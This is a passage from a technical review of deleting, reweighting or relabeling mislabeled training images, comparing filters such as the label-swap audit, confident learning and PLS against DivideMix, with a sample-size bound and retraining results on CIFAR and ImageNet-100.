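But the loss of images doesn't explain all of DivideMix's advantage. In Pleiss and colleagues' tests, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with every mislabeled image removed had an accuracy of 91.0% at 20% noise and 89.2% at 60%, so having half as many images left lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. DivideMix reached 95.7% at a nominal noise rate of 20%. Much of its lead over perfect deletion must come from the rest of its training procedure, such as blending images, which gave 92.3% on its own, and averaging two networks at test time. It would be fairer to compare DivideMix with a filter followed by the same procedure.

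Deleting flagged images also does less harm when they show none of the classes. Albert and colleagues studied web-search images, where this is the main type of error. A photograph of a restaurant labeled "pizza" has no correct label among the classes, so relabeling can't correct it. They trained a network only on the correctly labeled images and compared it with ordinary training on everything. At 20% noise, this perfect deletion raised accuracy from 56.9% to 60.2%, while deleting the images flagged by PLS, a noise-robust method, gave 59.5%. At 80% noise, accuracy was 38.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with perfect deletion and 45.1% with deletion by PLS.

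### Which correct labels are lost

The correctly labeled images that a filter deletes tend to be unusual for their class. Suppose 12 of 1,200 correctly labeled cats are hairless, and the filter deletes ten of them. The cat class loses less than 1% of its images, but the network has only two hairless examples left to learn from. If hairless cats are equally rare among the cats in a ten-class test set, they make up about 0.1% of its images, so test accuracy hardly changes.

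Filtering can also shrink some classes more than others. If a filter wrongly deletes 20% of the correctly labeled cat images and 1% of the correctly labeled truck images, a dataset that had 1,200 of each is left with 960 cats and 1,188 trucks. When Yu and colleagues retrained on the filtered Clothing1M data, they drew batches in which every given label was equally common. This corrects for the unequal class sizes but doesn't restore deleted images, such as those of the hairless cats. TURN draws the same number of images from every class, so if the filter leaves too few in one class, TURN uses fewer from all the others.

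Deletion also changes the mix of wrong labels. On the human labels of CIFAR-100, the label-swap audit misses errors between similar classes, the kind that neighboring images share, more often than other errors. Deletion therefore makes wrong labels less frequent but raises the share of them that are between similar classes from 35% to about 46%.

### How many correct labels can a filter afford to lose?

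A theorem by Lang and colleagues from 2022, which Shubham and colleagues use in their analysis of filtering, describes the trade-off between clean labels and enough images. It covers problems with two classes and limits how much worse a classifier trained on the kept examples can be than the best one possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the extra error is at most

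$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{n\,p_{\min}}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of kept examples, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the shares of wrong labels among the kept examples of each given class, $p_{\min}$ is the share of kept examples in the rarer class, and $V$ measures how flexible the classifier is. Deletion helps by lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, but it also lowers $n$.

If the classes are balanced and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each is wrong, the bound depends on the data only through

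$$n(1-2\varepsilon)^2,$$

which acts as an effective number of examples. For instance, 10,000 examples with 10% wrong labels count as much as 6,400 with none. A filter that removes all 1,000 wrong labels and no right ones leaves 9,000, so the bound improves. If it also deletes more than 2,600 right labels, fewer than 6,400 examples remain and the bound is worse than without filtering.

The next table gives this break-even point for a filter that finds every wrong label.

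| Noise rate | Share of right labels it can delete |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 55% |

A filter can therefore raise many false flags and still help when the noise rate is high, but very few when it is low. The bound also depends on class balance. If filtering reduces one class from 50% to 30% of the kept examples, the effective number of examples falls by another 40%.

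Fang and colleagues' filter is on the wrong side of this limit in one setting. On ImageNet-100 with 5% noise, using a vision transformer and all three scores, it had 17% precision and 99% recall, so it deleted about 6,500 wrong labels and 31,500 supposedly right ones, a quarter of all the right labels. At 40% noise, it deleted about 51,000 wrong labels and only 4,000 right ones.

Their retraining results match the direction the theory predicts. The largest improvement came from this combination of filter and network on ImageNet-100 at 40% noise, while accuracy fell in several settings with few wrong labels or strongly overlapping classes. The exact percentages in the table shouldn't be taken as predictions for such datasets, because the bound is very loose for deep networks, covers only two classes, and treats all correctly labeled examples as equally useful.

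### Filtering with pretrained networks

The best evidence for deletion comes from Li and colleagues' retraining experiments. They fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained networks, ViT-S and the convolutional ConvNeXt-T, each on 11 sets of noisy labels. They ran the label-swap audit on each final model, deleted the flagged images and trained again with the same settings and random seed.

Retraining without the images the audit removed raised accuracy in all 22 cases, by 11.5 points on average and by as much as 47. Deleting the same number of images at random changed accuracy by −1.7 to +1.8 points, so the benefit came from choosing the right images to delete. On clean labels, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the images, and retraining changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

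For ViT-S, Li and colleagues also deleted the images flagged by confident learning and the N images with the highest loss, where N is the number of images the audit had flagged. The table shows test accuracy in percent for eight of the 11 label sets and the mean over all of them.

| Labels | No deletion | Label-swap audit | Highest loss | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 94.6 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
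| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 91.0 | 95.6 | 93.7 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 72.1 | 89.1 | 81.0 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 90.6 | 98.1 | 96.5 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 48.1 | 94.7 | 75.5 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 68.9 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 54.1 | 86.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Food-101N | 80.3 | 82.2 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Mean of 11 | 77.3 | 90.2 | 85.8 | 90.3 |

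The same network reaches 98.4% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels. At 20% symmetric noise, deleting the images flagged as mislabeled gets within 0.3 points of that, so a noise-robust method could hardly do better. A pretrained network already has good features, which is probably why losing the deleted images barely lowers its accuracy.

The audit and confident learning give about equally accurate models on average, but confident learning did better on all six sets of human or web labels. On the human labels of CIFAR-100, its model was 3 points more accurate because it found many more of the errors. Of the labels it kept, 18% were wrong, compared with 26% for the audit, although it also deleted about 2,650 correctly labeled images, compared with about 460 for the audit. Confident learning needs four more training runs, which take about 23 minutes, compared with 14 seconds for an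 audit of 5,000 images.

The average gain of 11.5 points is larger than the gain to expect with ordinary labeling errors, because it includes the artificial noise and the deliberately bad "worst" labels. In the other ten cases, which used human or web labels, the average gain was about 2.5 points.

The baseline also makes deletion look better than it is, because Li and colleagues deliberately trained for 40 epochs, well past the point of best test accuracy. The largest gain, from 48.1% to 94.7%, is for CIFAR-10 at 60% symmetric noise. After two epochs, that network's predictions matched 39% of the given labels in a sample where about 42% of the labels were correct. If its wrong predictions were spread evenly over the classes, it was already classifying about 93% of the images correctly. This estimate comes from training images rather than a test set, but it suggests that stopping early would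 have achieved almost all of the gain without deleting any images.

Ahn and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a larger pretrained transformer, ViT-B/16, and reached 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise. Li and colleagues' ViT-S reached 54.1% when trained on all the images and 86.9% after suspected mislabeled ones were deleted. The networks differ in size and pretraining, but a 34-point gap between two ordinary fine-tuning runs suggests that the training schedule had a large effect.

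Li and colleagues didn't compare deletion with early stopping or any noise-robust training method. Their experiments show that deletion repairs the damage from long training on wrong labels, but they don't show whether it gives a more accurate model than training that avoids the damage.

Deleting mislabeled images produces a dataset that works with any later network or training method, a practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Shubham and colleagues point out that companies reuse datasets for several tasks and even sell them, often before anyone knows which models will train on them. Noise-robust training leaves the wrong labels in the dataset, so each project has to handle them again.

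A filter also produces a list that people can check. On the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, the audit flags about 2,600 of 50,000 images, and 93% of those labels are wrong. Someone who reviewed only these images could correct about 2,400 labels, a little over half of all the errors. Bahri and colleagues suggest also using a neighbor vote during labeling, to warn an annotator about a suspicious label and propose an alternative.

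### Between deleting and keeping

Many methods use a filter's scores without permanently deleting the images it flags. To isolate the benefit of keeping those images, an experiment should use the same scores throughout and change only how it treats the flagged images.

Lee and colleagues did this with CleanNet's scores, and giving suspicious images less weight was only 0.5 points more accurate than deleting them.

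Letting deleted images return can matter more. At 90% noise, TURN's repeated selection, which allows this, raised accuracy by more than 11 points with CLIP but by almost nothing with ViT-B/16. Presumably the first selection was already good enough with ViT-B/16, while CLIP needed some training before it could identify the wrong labels.

Relabeling keeps the images that deletion loses, but the new labels have to be accurate. The label-swap audit proposes a new label for each image it flags. Li and colleagues only tested retraining with the flagged images deleted, but their figures can be used to estimate the effect of relabeling. On CIFAR-10N, the proposed label is correct for 77 to 93% of the mislabeled images, depending on the network and the version of the labels. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, it is correct for 39 to 65%. The table applies these ranges to the images that the audit flags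 with ViT-S.

| | CIFAR-10N, "worst" | CIFAR-100, human |
|---|---|---|
| Images left after deletion | 35,100 | 39,700 |
| Wrong labels after deletion | 16% | 26% |
| Images after relabeling | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong labels after relabeling | 14–19% | 28–33% |

On the CIFAR-10N labels, relabeling would add about 15,000 images without changing the noise rate much, so it should improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it would add about 10,000 images but also more wrong labels, so it could raise or lower accuracy. The proposed labels may be more accurate for flagged images than for mislabeled images in general, which would favor relabeling.

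DivideMix trains on suspicious images without their labels, but its published results don't fully separate the benefit of those images from the benefit of its other parts. In several of its tests, the images helped mainly by being blended with labeled ones. The accounting for BHN suggests that suspicious images should matter most at high noise rates, when deleting them leaves few images to train on.

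Another kind of hybrid combines two detectors that make different mistakes. PLS, which looks for small losses, usually recognized the valuable images on plain backgrounds that Albert and colleagues' filter with label-free features had lost. The correlation between these two detectors' scores was below 0.5, whereas it was above 0.8 between PLS and a detector based on neighbors' labels.

Their method, PLS-LSA, works as follows:

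1. Train a network on the images with SimCLR, which uses no labels, and take features from one of its earlier layers.
2. At every second epoch, fit a linear classifier that predicts PLS's flags from these features, and use its output to decide which images to trust.
3. In the other epochs, use PLS's own flags.

The linear classifier can correct some of PLS's mistakes because it has to fit a simple boundary to all the flags at once. Albert and colleagues found that about 100 hand-checked images are also enough to fit it well. Alternating between the two detectors gave better accuracy than combining them by voting or applying one after the other. They suggest that alternating keeps the network from becoming biased toward either detector's mistakes.

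A filter can also be used to prepare the data for noise-robust training. In Jia, Li and colleagues' test on bird photographs, correcting the most suspicious labels before running DivideMix raised accuracy by about 1 point, even though at least half of the wrong labels remained.
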